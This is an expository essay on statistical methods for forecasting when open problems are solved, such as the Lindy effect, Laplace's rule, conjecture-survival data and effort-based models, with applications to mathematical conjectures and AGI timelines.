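The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) defend Gott's main idea in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, but give up some of its details. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them, one that has been shooting for minutes and one that has been shooting for years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped while they watched, but would find it remarkable if the second did. Elliott Sober, a critic of Gott's argument, thinks the visitor should collect data before predicting anything. Monton and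 Kierland reply that people may need a forecast before they have the data, and sometimes can't get any.

Their main answer to Caves is that the prior may describe the things that exist now rather than all that will ever exist. If someone thinks that the problems open today are evenly divided between 10-year and 100-year ones, then a problem in its fifth year is ten times as likely to be a 10-year problem as a 100-year one, so its age is informative. They think neither reading of the prior is required. They add that Caves's objection relies on the assumption that such things are spread randomly through time, and that age can be informative to someone who has evidence against it.

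Monton and Kierland also accuse Caves of attacking a universal rule that Gott never proposed, since Gott says that data on lifespans take precedence. They have a point, although Gott did apply the formula to his own life expectancy. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. In Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), Gott said that he didn't bet, and that the formula would work for about 95% of all 24 dogs. By 2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won every bet. Caves had selected the six by age, and everyone knows roughly how long dogs live.

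Another of Caves's examples is closer to an open problem because it concerns the wait for a success. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Caves points out that giving each of the 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. Neither figure is obviously right, but the second uses knowledge about the competition rather than only the length of the wait. For an open problem, the corresponding knowledge would be recent partial results and how similar problems were solved, and Caves thinks such current information is usually a better guide than age.

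### Right half the time and still far off

Gott's rule is well calibrated even for human lifespans, in Ord's sense that its guesses are too low exactly half the time. Suppose someone estimates a person's remaining life once a year, and always guesses that it equals the person's present age. If the person dies at 80, every guess before 40 is too low and every guess after 40 is too high. Everyone's guesses switch from too low to too high halfway through life, so half the guesses across a population are too low, whatever the distribution of lifespans.

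Predicting that something will last as long again as it already has can still give a bad estimate, such as another 70 years for a 70-year-old. An estimate from a life table is too low just as often, but its errors are much smaller. Ord shows that the two estimates are the same only when lifespans follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was resolved in November 2026. Someone who guessed every year that it would stay open for as long again would have guessed too low until about 1942 and too high after that. In October 2026 the guess would have been 167 years, and the problem was resolved the next month. The low and high guesses balanced over the problem's whole life, even though the last one was far off. They balance only if the problem is eventually solved, because every guess is too low for a problem that nobody ever solves.

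### How people come across famous problems

Gott's argument works only if the moment at which someone observes the problem is unrelated to the stage the problem has reached. In his own example of a bad moment, a wedding guest should not conclude one minute after the vows that the marriage probably has less than 39 minutes left. Monton and Kierland describe a tour bus that takes visitors to see a geyser start. The visitors can't infer how long the eruption will last from its first few minutes, because they would have seen those minutes however long it lasted.

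People seldom meet open problems at random moments either. A specialist may hear of a conjecture in the week someone poses it, and would then predict, by the "as long again" rule, that it will stay open for another week. The general public often hears of a problem because somebody has just made progress on it, which may well be late in the time it stays open. The date Gott used for the Broadway plays at least had no connection to the plays. Someone who asks about P versus NP in December 2026 because AI has just settled the Riemann hypothesis hasn't picked an arbitrary date in that sense, because the tools have changed.

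Famous open problems also tend to be old, because a conjecture settled within two years rarely becomes famous. A list of them is therefore selected for age, like Caves's six oldest dogs. If problem lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, this selection doesn't matter, because the "as long again" rule holds at every age. If they instead have a typical length, the rule overestimates the remaining time most for the oldest problems.

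Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a problem becomes famous only after going unsolved for thirty years. Someone who starts with an opinion about famous problems, such as that they tend to take a century, has already allowed for those thirty years. Counting them again as fresh failures makes the forecast too long. The years count in full only for someone who starts with an opinion about all problems, including the many that people solved quickly and forgot.

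Ord's argument avoids most of these difficulties. It requires uncertainty about the solution rate and an accurate record of failure. Someone who has followed a problem since it was posed can use the argument just as well as someone who comes across the problem by chance.

### An early forecast for a research goal

In *Predicting AGI* (2013), Fallenstein and Mennen used a Pareto distribution to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress artificial general intelligence (AGI) needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. Benja Fallenstein was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and Alex Mennen was a student at Berkeley. MIRI's *New Paper* quotes their comparison of this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway.

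This choice fits the distribution well. People should forecast from age alone only when they can't tell how much work remains. Fallenstein and Mennen justified the Pareto form partly by Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate and partly by dimensional analysis. The dimensional argument is that if the only known quantity is a length of time, the forecast can depend only on ratios to that length.

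According to MIRI, they argued that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. This may surprise anyone who thinks of the Lindy effect as a reason to expect long waits. For a problem that has been open for 50 years, a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 gives a median wait of another 50 years, but still a 17% chance of success within ten. A bell curve centred on 50 years, with a standard deviation of 15, gives less than a 0.5% chance of success within ten.

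The paper dates from 2013, when AGI forecasters had little evidence beyond the number of years already spent on the problem. Open Philanthropy later published Davidson's version, which also accounts for the number of researchers and the amount of computing power.

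## How long have mathematical conjectures stayed open?

Laplace's rule and the Lindy effect both rest on assumptions about solution rates. Several people have tried to check these assumptions by recording when past conjectures were posed and settled. A constant yearly chance of solution fits their data fairly well, which would make a conjecture's age useless for forecasting. But the data are poor, and the way people compile lists of conjectures can make the chance look constant when it isn't.

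In an early attempt of this kind, Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate what share of such problems are solved within a given number of years. *New Scientist* gave P versus NP a 50% chance of being solved by 2024 based on this work. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. One reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems. A letter in the magazine added that past waits are a guide to future ones only if the pace of mathematics stays the same, and there are now many more mathematicians, with better tools. Both objections are sound, and a larger sample helps only with the first.

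### Conjectures that are still open

Suppose a list contains eight conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 5, 20 and 60 years. The other five are still open after 10, 30, 40, 80 and 100 years. The median wait for the solved ones is 20 years, but this leaves out the two conjectures that have lasted longest.

Statisticians call the five open cases censored, because we know only that each wait will be longer than the conjecture's present age. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle censored cases, includes each conjecture for as long as it was under observation. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes the conjectures that were open and under observation just before that age and calculates the share that stayed open beyond it. Multiplying these shares gives the survival function.

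| Age at which a solution came | Conjectures observed up to that age | Share that got past it | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 20 years | 6 | 5/6 | 73% |
| 60 years | 3 | 2/3 | 49% |

The ten-year-old conjecture counts in the top row and then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 20 years. The estimate falls below one half at 60 years, so the estimated median wait is three times the median for the solved conjectures alone. The method assumes that conjectures that drop out are as likely to be solved later as the others that reached the same age.

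If the hazard rate is constant, we can estimate it by dividing the number of solutions by the total years open. The eight conjectures were open for 345 years in total and three were solved, so the rate is 0.87% a year. The half-life, the time in which half the conjectures are solved, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by this rate, or 80 years.

### A mean of 100 years and a half-life of 117

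Hisano and Sornette took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and dropped 16 that they could not date exactly. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open. They then simulated histories of mathematics, in which people pose conjectures at a growing rate and each one takes a random time to solve, and looked for the distribution of times that best reproduced the real list. When they assumed that an open conjecture is equally likely to be solved in any year, the best fit was a chance of about 1% a year.

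The research group AI Impacts also used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, collecting them in 2014 and updating their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the Kaplan–Meier curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years.

The 100 years usually quoted from the 2012 paper is a mean and the 117 years is a median, so the two results look more alike than they are. When both are converted to the same measure, the rates differ by a factor of 1.7.

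| Estimate | Yearly rate | Half-life | Mean wait | Chance of lasting 55 years | Chance of a solution in any ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 58% | 10% |
| AI Impacts | 0.59% | 117 years | 169 years | 72% | 6% |

Their agreement is weak confirmation in any case, since both lists came from Wikipedia and must overlap a good deal.

Hisano and Sornette lowered *New Scientist*'s forecast of the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 from 50% to 41%. This seems inconsistent with their own rate of 1% a year, which gives a problem still open in 2012 an 11% chance of being solved by 2024. The same rate gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, so they seem to have calculated the chance for a newly posed problem and left out the 41 years P versus NP had already been open. They mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians,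 but 2% annual growth in the solution rate from 2012 would only have raised the 11% to 13%.

P versus NP is still open in December 2026, which is very little evidence against any of these forecasts. Someone who found the 50% and 11% forecasts equally credible in 2012 should now give 64% credence to the lower one. One problem can't provide much more evidence than that, so testing a forecasting method takes a large set of problems.

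### Does the chance of a solution fall with age?

If an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, whatever its age, then one open for 300 years has the same 10% chance of being solved in the next decade as one open for 30. The unit-free version of Laplace's rule instead gives 3% for the older conjecture and 25% for the younger.

Lipton and his co-author Ken Regan noticed a similar conflict with Gott's argument. If a conjecture has been open for 87 years, Gott's formula gives it a 75% chance of lasting at least another 29, and a constant 1% chance of being solved each year gives slightly less. At 300 years, Gott's formula gives a 75% chance of lasting another century, while the constant rate gives 37%. They concluded that at least one of the two lines of reasoning must be wrong.

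The constant rate fits very old conjectures poorly. The honeycomb conjecture, that a hexagonal grid divides a plane into equal areas with the least total perimeter, was recorded by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At 1% a year, a given conjecture has less than one chance in 500 million of lasting that long. Hardly anyone can have been working on it for most of that time, so the poor fit may be due more to counting in years than to the conjecture itself. About half a dozen solved conjectures fit the model badly.

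The constant rate was also only one of four distributions that Hisano and Sornette tried. They found no significant difference in how well the four fitted. Distributions whose tails fall off exponentially did slightly better, and they chose the constant rate because it was the simplest. Their fitted parameters imply very different futures for an old conjecture, as these median further waits show:

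| Fitted distribution | Newly posed | Open for 50 years | Open for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 32 years | 33 years |
| Exponential (constant rate) | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 76 years | 133 years |
| Burr type III | 15 years | 215 years | about 720 years |

The same 144 conjectures are therefore consistent with an old conjecture needing half as much more time to be solved as a new one, the same amount, or nearly fifty times as much. The published version, Hisano and Sornette (2014), appeared in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* with a more cautious title, *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. In the abstract, Hisano and Sornette still present the 1% rate as a model they "cannot really reject", which is a fair description of the evidence.

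A constant rate of solution would be surprising in a set of conjectures of mixed difficulty, since the rate should fall as the easy ones are solved. Growing effort might cancel this fall by raising every conjecture's yearly chance of being solved. The constant rate might also result from how the conjectures on the list were selected.

### How a conjecture gets onto a list

Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, because quickly settled conjectures rarely become famous. Leaving out quick solutions makes the rate at which young conjectures are solved look too low.

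Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. An unanswered question from 1750 may have been forgotten, while one from the same year that was solved in 1890 is in the textbooks. This makes the solution rate for old conjectures look too high. Together, the two biases would flatten a rate that really falls with age and, if strong enough, would make it look constant.

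The missing quick solutions could by themselves make the yearly rate of solution look constant. Suppose the 500 easy and 500 hard problems of the earlier example became famous only after thirty years unsolved. Among the famous ones, the yearly rate would start at 0.9% and fall gradually to 0.5%. A small sample would not distinguish that from a constant rate.

Bergal also suggests that a conjecture may become notable because it was hard to solve. If so, the estimated rates would be too low for conjectures in general, regardless of any effect on the shape of the curve.

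Growth in mathematics distorts the waits in another way. The number of conjectures on the 2012 list grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, close to the growth of world population over the same period. A conjecture that took 100 years can appear among the solved ones only if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago, when people were posing about a seventh as many. Long waits are therefore rare among solved conjectures even if they are common in general. With conjectures growing at a rate a and a constant solution rate λ, the waits among the solved ones follow

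$$p(t)\;\propto\; e^{-at}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a is 2% and λ is 1%, the average wait among solved conjectures is 33 years, although the true average is 100 years. A sample of only solved problems, like Arbesman and Courtland's, therefore understates the average wait.

(Lipton and Regan took a 2% curve in the 2012 paper for a solution rate that fits even better once the quickly solved conjectures are gone. The 2% is the growth rate of the number of conjectures.)

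The same growth rate largely explains the estimate of 1%. If 1% of open conjectures are solved each year while the number of open ones grows by 2%, the solved total grows by one for every two added to the open total, so in the long run there is one solved conjecture for every two open ones. Hisano and Sornette fitted their simulations to almost exactly this ratio, 42 solved to 80 open. The full list had 60 solved and 84 open, and the same reasoning would give a rate of 1.4% and a half-life of 49 years instead of 69.

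The 42 and the 80 are presumably the conjectures that remained after they removed everything under 20 years, as they did for their best-fitting curves. If so, only four of the 84 open conjectures were less than 20 years old. Given the growth rate and a 1% solution rate, the list should have had about 66 open conjectures that young to go with the 80 older ones. It should also have had about 35 conjectures solved within 20 years, but it had 18. Recent conjectures were almost entirely absent, probably because a conjecture takes decades to become famous enough for such a list. The data therefore include very little information about conjectures' first 20 years, when a falling solution rate would be easiest to see.

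### A forecast fixed in advance

Nuño Sempere's test of Laplace's rule, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), avoids some of these biases by fixing the list of conjectures first, then waiting to see which are solved. It starts from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022. A conjecture stays in the sample even if it is later solved or forgotten.

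Sempere's January 2023 write-up, *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*, describes 206 open conjectures. Sempere left out combinatorial games, many short conjectures about primes, and problems without a substantial Wikipedia entry, since it would be hard to find out when those problems were posed or solved. Some starting dates are approximate. Sempere then used Laplace's rule, with each year as one trial, to assign each conjecture a probability based only on its age.

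Sempere simulated 10,000 possible futures to turn the probabilities into a forecast for the whole list. The table compares the results with what the two constant rates would give for the same 206 conjectures.

| Forecast for the number solved | In 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, average | 10.7 | 17.2 | 31.2 |
| Laplace's rule, 90% range | 6 to 16 | 11 to 24 | 23 to 40 |
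| Constant rate of 1% a year | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Half-life of 117 years | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Laplace's rule gives higher totals because many of the conjectures are less than a century old, and the rule implies a yearly chance above 1% for those. A count of 12 after ten years would be evidence against Laplace's rule, and a count of 31 would be evidence against both constant rates.

The three-year mark passed in November 2025, and Sempere does not appear to have published a score. By then mathematicians had settled some problems that were open when the list was fixed, including the einstein problem (finding a single tile that covers the plane but never in a repeating pattern), the bunkbed conjecture about random networks, and the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in analysis. In 2026 they settled about a dozen more well-known problems, nearly all with the help of AI. These include Crouzeix's conjecture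 about matrices and the invariant subspace problem.

These can't simply be added up, because some may not be among the 206 and others are only partly solved. In 2025, mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, but it remains open in higher dimensions. The Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, is now known to be false in three or more dimensions but is still open in two. A scorer would need a rule for such cases, and the published description has none. Partial solutions could easily decide whether the count falls inside the three-year forecast's range.

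Laplace's rule implies about three solutions a year for this list. If most of the dozen are on it, 2026 had several times as many, and the five-year count in late 2027 could well exceed 24.

A count that high could be evidence of new tools rather than of a flaw in how the rule treats age. Sempere's simulation assumes that solving one conjecture has no bearing on the others, but a new tool could help with many at once. The true range of possible totals is therefore wider than the forecast shows.

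A more basic limit is that the total number of solutions can barely distinguish Laplace's rule from a constant rate. A rate of 1.76% a year for every conjecture would give 10.7 solutions in three years, 17.5 in five and 33.5 in ten, nearly the same as Laplace's rule. The two forecasts differ on which conjectures are likely to be solved. Under Laplace's rule, a 30-year-old conjecture is about six times as likely to be solved in a given year as a 200-year-old one, so a better score would compare solutions in the younger half of the list with those in the older half. The dataset already includes the dates needed for this.

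### Problems that are not famous

Fame has less effect on collections of problems that specialists keep for one another. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, most of them little known outside their fields, and a public database records their status. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the resolved share rose from 35.5% in September 2025 to 47.2% in October 2026. In those thirteen months, 177 of the roughly 640 open problems changed from open to resolved, a rate of about 25% a year. If the problems were on average about 50 years old in 2025, the 35.5% resolved by then would imply that slightly less than 1% of the open problems were resolved each year.

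That comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because the dates show when the database was changed. If an editor learns in 2026 that somebody solved a problem in 1988, the change is dated 2026. The data can't show how much of the increase is new mathematics and how much is better record-keeping.

The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory (the algebra of symmetry), has better dates because problems are added when people pose them. This also means that a problem doesn't have to stay unsolved for decades to be included. Group theorists started the notebook in 1965 and have published a new issue every two to four years since. In the 21st issue, *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (2026), Khukhro and Mazurov report that more than three quarters of the problems from the first two issues have been solved.

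If the rate was constant, solving three quarters of the problems in 60 years means a half-life of at most 30 years. At the 1% rate from the Wikipedia list, more than half of the problems would still be open, and at the AI Impacts rate about 70% would be. Problems that didn't have to be famous to be listed seem to be solved two to four times as fast, which would be expected if lists of famous conjectures leave out problems that were solved quickly. Group theory may also be a more tractable field, and a single collection isn't enough to rule that out.

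The Notebook also offers a rough check on whether the rate falls with age. Its editors moved every problem solved by the previous issue, in 2022, to a separate archive, and they mark later solutions in the main text. Counting the entries for the three oldest issues gives these figures, where the highest problem number still in print is a lower limit on how many problems the issue had:

| Issue | Problems originally, at least | Open in 2022 | Solved since |
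|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 87 | 20 | 0 |
| 1967 | 84 | 21 | 2 |
| 1969 | 60 | 17 | 2 |

About a quarter of the problems were open in 2022, after an average of 55 years, which implies that about 2.5% of the open problems were solved each year. This estimate is slightly too high if the solved problems include the few that the editors removed at their authors' request. If the rate had stayed the same, about six of the remaining 58 would have been solved by the end of 2026.

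Four were solved, which is consistent with a constant rate, but AI systems found three of the four solutions, all in 2026. Without those three, only one problem would have been solved, and the chance of one or none when six are expected is about 2%. This suggests that by 2022 people were solving the old problems more slowly than they used to, as the Lindy effect implies. These numbers are small, though, and mathematicians might have solved one or two of the three without AI. Two more problems from the 1969 issue have AI solutions that nobody has confirmed yet, and they are listed as open in the table.

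A problem can also stay open because no one can say when it has been solved, even after mathematicians have proved many theorems about it. Half of the 20 problems left from 1965 call for a description, a classification or a set of conditions rather than a yes-or-no answer. One is to describe the automorphism group of a free solvable group, and another is to find the conditions under which a group of matrices can be given a consistent order.

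## Should the clock count years or effort?

In all these records, a year counts the same whether fifty mathematicians worked on a conjecture or none did. Counting work instead would fix that, but it requires forecasting in units of work and measuring the work done, and the measuring is harder.

### Every doubling adds the same chance

Cotton-Barratt built such a forecast in 2014 on his threshold model, in which D is the total effort a problem needs. He intends the model for problems that need solving only once and don't closely resemble others. Proofreading a long book doesn't qualify, because you can estimate the total time from a few pages. Timing the first few parts of a research problem is much less useful, since a single part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

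The forecast is for people who don't know D even roughly, and he has a test for that: there should be no amount X for which a person puts more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. Someone who passes has to spread their probability over more than three factors of ten. Cotton-Barratt approximates such beliefs with a box, which gives every factor of ten the same probability between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Statisticians call this distribution log-uniform. Its density at D is proportional to 1/D, and integrating from x to z gives the chance that people solve the problem before their total effort reaches z:

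$$P(D\le z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Doubling the total effort z adds ln 2 to the numerator whatever z was, so each doubling adds the same chance of success. Suppose someone thinks a problem will take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Each factor of ten in that range then has a 25% chance of containing the amount needed, and each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points. The first doubling takes another 10 researcher-years, and the last takes another 50,000.

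Those are chances as seen before the work starts. Once people have spent z without success, D must be greater than z. Cutting off the part of the box below z and rescaling the rest gives the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem:

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

Cotton-Barratt compares this with a Pareto distribution, which follows from a prior with no preferred scale at all. If its exponent is α, the chance from one more unit is

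$$\frac{\alpha}{z}$$

Under both distributions, the chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem falls in proportion to the work already done. After 1,000 researcher-years on the problem above, that chance is 1 in 4,600 under the box distribution and 1 in 1,000 under a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

The exponent is hard to choose by introspection, and Cotton-Barratt finds it more natural to estimate an upper limit on the difficulty. Comparing the two formulas shows that an exponent of 1 matches a box whose upper limit is only 2.7 times the effort so far, which is rather optimistic for a problem of unknown difficulty. An exponent of 1 comes from applying the unit-free version of Laplace's rule, which assumes one virtual success, to work instead of years. Assuming half a virtual success gives an exponent of one half.

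Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from one problem to a field. If a field's problems differ in difficulty by several factors of ten, and their benefits are unrelated to their difficulty, each doubling of the field's total effort should yield about the same benefit. In his example, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them in parallel. They solve 16 with the first 200 units of effort, 58 with the first 1,000 and 81 with the first 2,000. Working through the example shows that successive doublings from 250 units to 2,000 add 17, 20 and 23 solutions, so the rule is only approximate even here. He expects the rule to be least accurate near the beginning and the end of a field.

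### Where the model fails

The box suits people who know almost nothing about the difficulty, but people often know something. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will predictably take 1,000 units. Its total difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. In the opposite case, people know a slow, repetitive method that would take 100,000 units, but there may be a quicker one. Much of the probability is then at 100,000.

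The formulas also give some chance of success at every moment, even when researchers can see that they aren't close. Nobody thinks spending another $100 today will solve nuclear fusion, for example. Cotton-Barratt doesn't consider this a serious fault, because he wants to know how much extra work helps in the long run. It matters more to someone predicting when a problem will be solved. Like Laplace's rule, a Pareto distribution also implies that every problem has a solution.

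Thomas Kwa uses the doubling rule in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. He assumes a baseline 10% chance of solving a problem per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and he thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that. A reader replied that assuming equal returns per doubling just reflects ignorance. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have produced and distributed one, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

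The participants then considered a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. Another thought that less than 1% was reasonable if the student couldn't learn anything new, because they would already have tried every method they knew. I think the second participant has found a gap in the model, which treats the student as having as many untried ideas in the second 100 hours as in the first.

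### Two problems of the same age

Suppose two problems are both 50 years old, but one has had 20 researcher-years of work and the other 5,000. If difficulty, measured in researcher-years, follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, a problem that has had z researcher-years of work stays unsolved through another e researcher-years with probability z/(z+e). The chance that another 100 researcher-years will solve the problem is therefore 100/120, or 83%, for the first and 100/5,100, or 2%, for the second. Using calendar years in the same formula gives both problems a 10/60, or 16.7%, chance of being solved within ten years.

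The 83% depends heavily on the exponent, but the contrast between the two problems doesn't:

| Exponent | Chance that 100 more researcher-years suffice, after 20 | The same, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 2.0% |
| 1/2 | 59% | 1.0% |
| 1/5 | 30% | 0.4% |

At its average pace so far, the first problem would need 250 years to receive a hundred researcher-years of work, and the second would need one. If both continue at those paces for ten years, the first gets 4 more researcher-years and the second gets 1,000. That adds a fifth to each problem's previous total, so the effort clock also gives each a 16.7% chance. The two clocks give different results only when the pace of work changes. The effort clock is therefore the better one for deciding whether to put a new team on a neglected problem, but counting years works nearly as well for someone who expects the pace to stay the same.

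The comparison also assumes that people neglected the first problem for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Kwa quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". Those problems had almost no researcher-years behind them, but it doesn't follow that another hundred would probably be enough to solve them. If experts give up on a problem after an afternoon, their judgment is evidence of its difficulty that a count of hours leaves out.

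### A constant yearly chance can hide a Lindy effect

The conjecture data fit a constant yearly chance of solution fairly well, which looks like evidence against the Lindy effect. But the effect could still hold in effort if the amount of work has been growing. Suppose that the total effort on a problem starts at E₀ and grows at a constant rate g:

$$E(t)=E_0e^{gt}$$

Suppose also that difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, so that the chance of the problem staying open until total effort reaches E is (E₀/E)^α. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

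$$S(t)=\left(\frac{E_0}{E_0e^{gt}}\right)^{\alpha}=e^{-\alpha g t}$$

This is the survival function of a problem with a constant yearly rate of solution, αg. With an exponent of one half and 2% growth, the rate is 1% a year at every age. A problem that is 150 years older than another has received 20 times as much work and will probably need 20 times as much further work, but it will get that work in the same number of years.

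The result follows from assumptions, and the data don't establish it. Every problem must have the same exponent, the total work on each must grow at the same steady rate, and a researcher-year must be worth the same whenever someone puts it in. Some relevant work must also exist before anyone poses the problem, since a total that starts at zero can't grow by a fixed percentage. If the work does start from zero, total effort at first grows much faster than 2% a year. The yearly rate in the example would then be 5.5% after ten years and 1.6% after fifty, and would slowly approach 1%.

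Hisano and Sornette made a similar point when they wrote that growth in the number of mathematicians "essentially hides the true distribution". If we use world population growth of about 2% a year as a proxy for growth in effort, their rate of 1% a year implies an exponent of about one half, and the AI Impacts rate implies about 0.3. Hisano and Sornette think population growth probably understates growth in the number of mathematicians. If that number grew by 4% a year, the same 1% rate would imply an exponent of a quarter.

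The weakest assumption is that the work on each conjecture grew. The number of conjectures on the list grew about as fast as the population, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may not have risen at all. If the amount of work on a conjecture stayed the same each year, its yearly chance of being solved would fall with age. The derivation still holds if progress elsewhere in mathematics counts as work on every conjecture, because new methods in one area often help in another. That is plausible for some conjectures, but it is hard to measure.

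Cotton-Barratt worked out the corresponding result for the box. When spending grows exponentially, the chance that the solution comes in any particular future year, as seen from today, is constant until total spending reaches the upper limit. If the limit is 100 times the present total and spending grows by 5% a year, the limit is 94 years away and each of those years has about a 1.1% chance. The hazard rate still rises, because each year without a solution leaves fewer possible dates. A problem that is still open halfway through has a 2.1% chance of being solved in the next year.

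A constant growth rate also makes total effort easy to estimate, since the total is roughly one year of current work divided by the growth rate. All the work ever done amounts to about 50 years at today's pace if growth is 2%, and about five or six years if it is 20%. The figures below assume 2% growth to date and an exponent of one half, and show what happens if the pace then changes.

| Annual work from now on | Chance of a solution within ten years | Yearly rate after fifty years |
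|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0% | 0% |
| Stays at today's level | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Keeps growing by 2% a year | 9.5% | 1% |
| Grows by 20% a year | 22% | 10% |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays level | 42% | 0.9% |

A forecaster who fitted a constant 1% a year to the old record would give 10% in every row. The tenfold jump raises the yearly rate a lot for a decade or two, but fifty years later the rate is slightly lower than before the jump, because so much more work has failed by then.

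### Davidson's trials

In 2021, Davidson built an effort clock by defining a trial in Laplace's rule as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. A trial therefore takes one researcher-year in a field that has already had 100, and 100 researcher-years in a field that has had 10,000. The more obvious definition of a trial, one researcher-year, leads back to something close to the Pareto distribution.

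He justifies this with a model of research from economics. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, the model has

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\phi}$$

where δ is a constant and φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and a negative φ means that the easy ideas run out. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because research workforces grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. Solving the equation then makes A proportional, in the long run, to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1−φ). Each 1% increase in total research therefore raises technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that each such rise has the same unknown chance of bringing success.

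If that chance were known to be p, difficulty would follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 100p. Davidson's method in effect assumes a Pareto distribution with an unknown exponent and lowers the estimate of that exponent after each failed trial. When research grows at a constant rate, each year contains the same number of trials, so his forecast falls with a problem's age, just as it does when Laplace's rule is applied to calendar years. The constant yearly rate in the earlier derivation requires a known exponent.

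Davidson recommends estimating the first-trial probability from several reference classes and weighting the estimates by how relevant each class is. In an illustration with invented numbers, 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/61 per year. For AGI he used four real classes. One was ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build, for which he listed 11 successes with a median time of 75 years. Another was mathematical conjectures, which had the best data, but he considered them the least informative because proving a conjecture is so different from building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per calendar year, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

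To convert this to effort, he took the growth of US research and development, 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, as typical of a research field. That rate gives about 4.2 trials a year. He then chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast whether the clock counts years or effort. A chance of 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per trial. A field that grows faster than 4.3% gets through more trials each year, so its chance of success each year is higher.

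These methods differ a good deal in how much a doubling of total effort should help:

| Belief about difficulty | Chance that doubling total effort brings a solution |
|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 50% |
| Pareto, exponent 1/2 | 29% |
| Box with an upper limit 100 times the effort so far | 15% |
| Davidson's central prior for AGI, before any failures | 5% |

The last row is lowest mainly because Davidson started from the view that AGI would probably take centuries.

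For AI, Davidson also ran the calculation with computing power, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to train a single system. He would have preferred to use the total for all AI research, but that is harder to measure. To set the first-trial probability, he needed a rate for converting researcher-years into computing power. Better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five and a half doublings of computing power. One test is weak evidence for this rate, and he also tried values from 1 to 10.

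### Which errors in counting matter

Both the Pareto formula and Davidson's trials depend only on ratios of effort, so even large errors in an effort clock don't change the forecast if they affect past and future effort by the same factor. For example, if half of all work on a problem, past and future, duplicates other work, the true totals are half the recorded ones and the forecast stays the same. Unequal skill doesn't change the forecast either, as long as the mix of strong and weak researchers stays the same.

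Better tools can make future work count for more than past work. Suppose that a problem has had 5,000 researcher-years of work and a new tool makes researchers ten times as productive. The next 100 researcher-years then count as 1,000 of the old kind. With an exponent of 1, the chance that they solve the problem is 17%, but counting researcher-years without adjusting for the tool would give only 2%.

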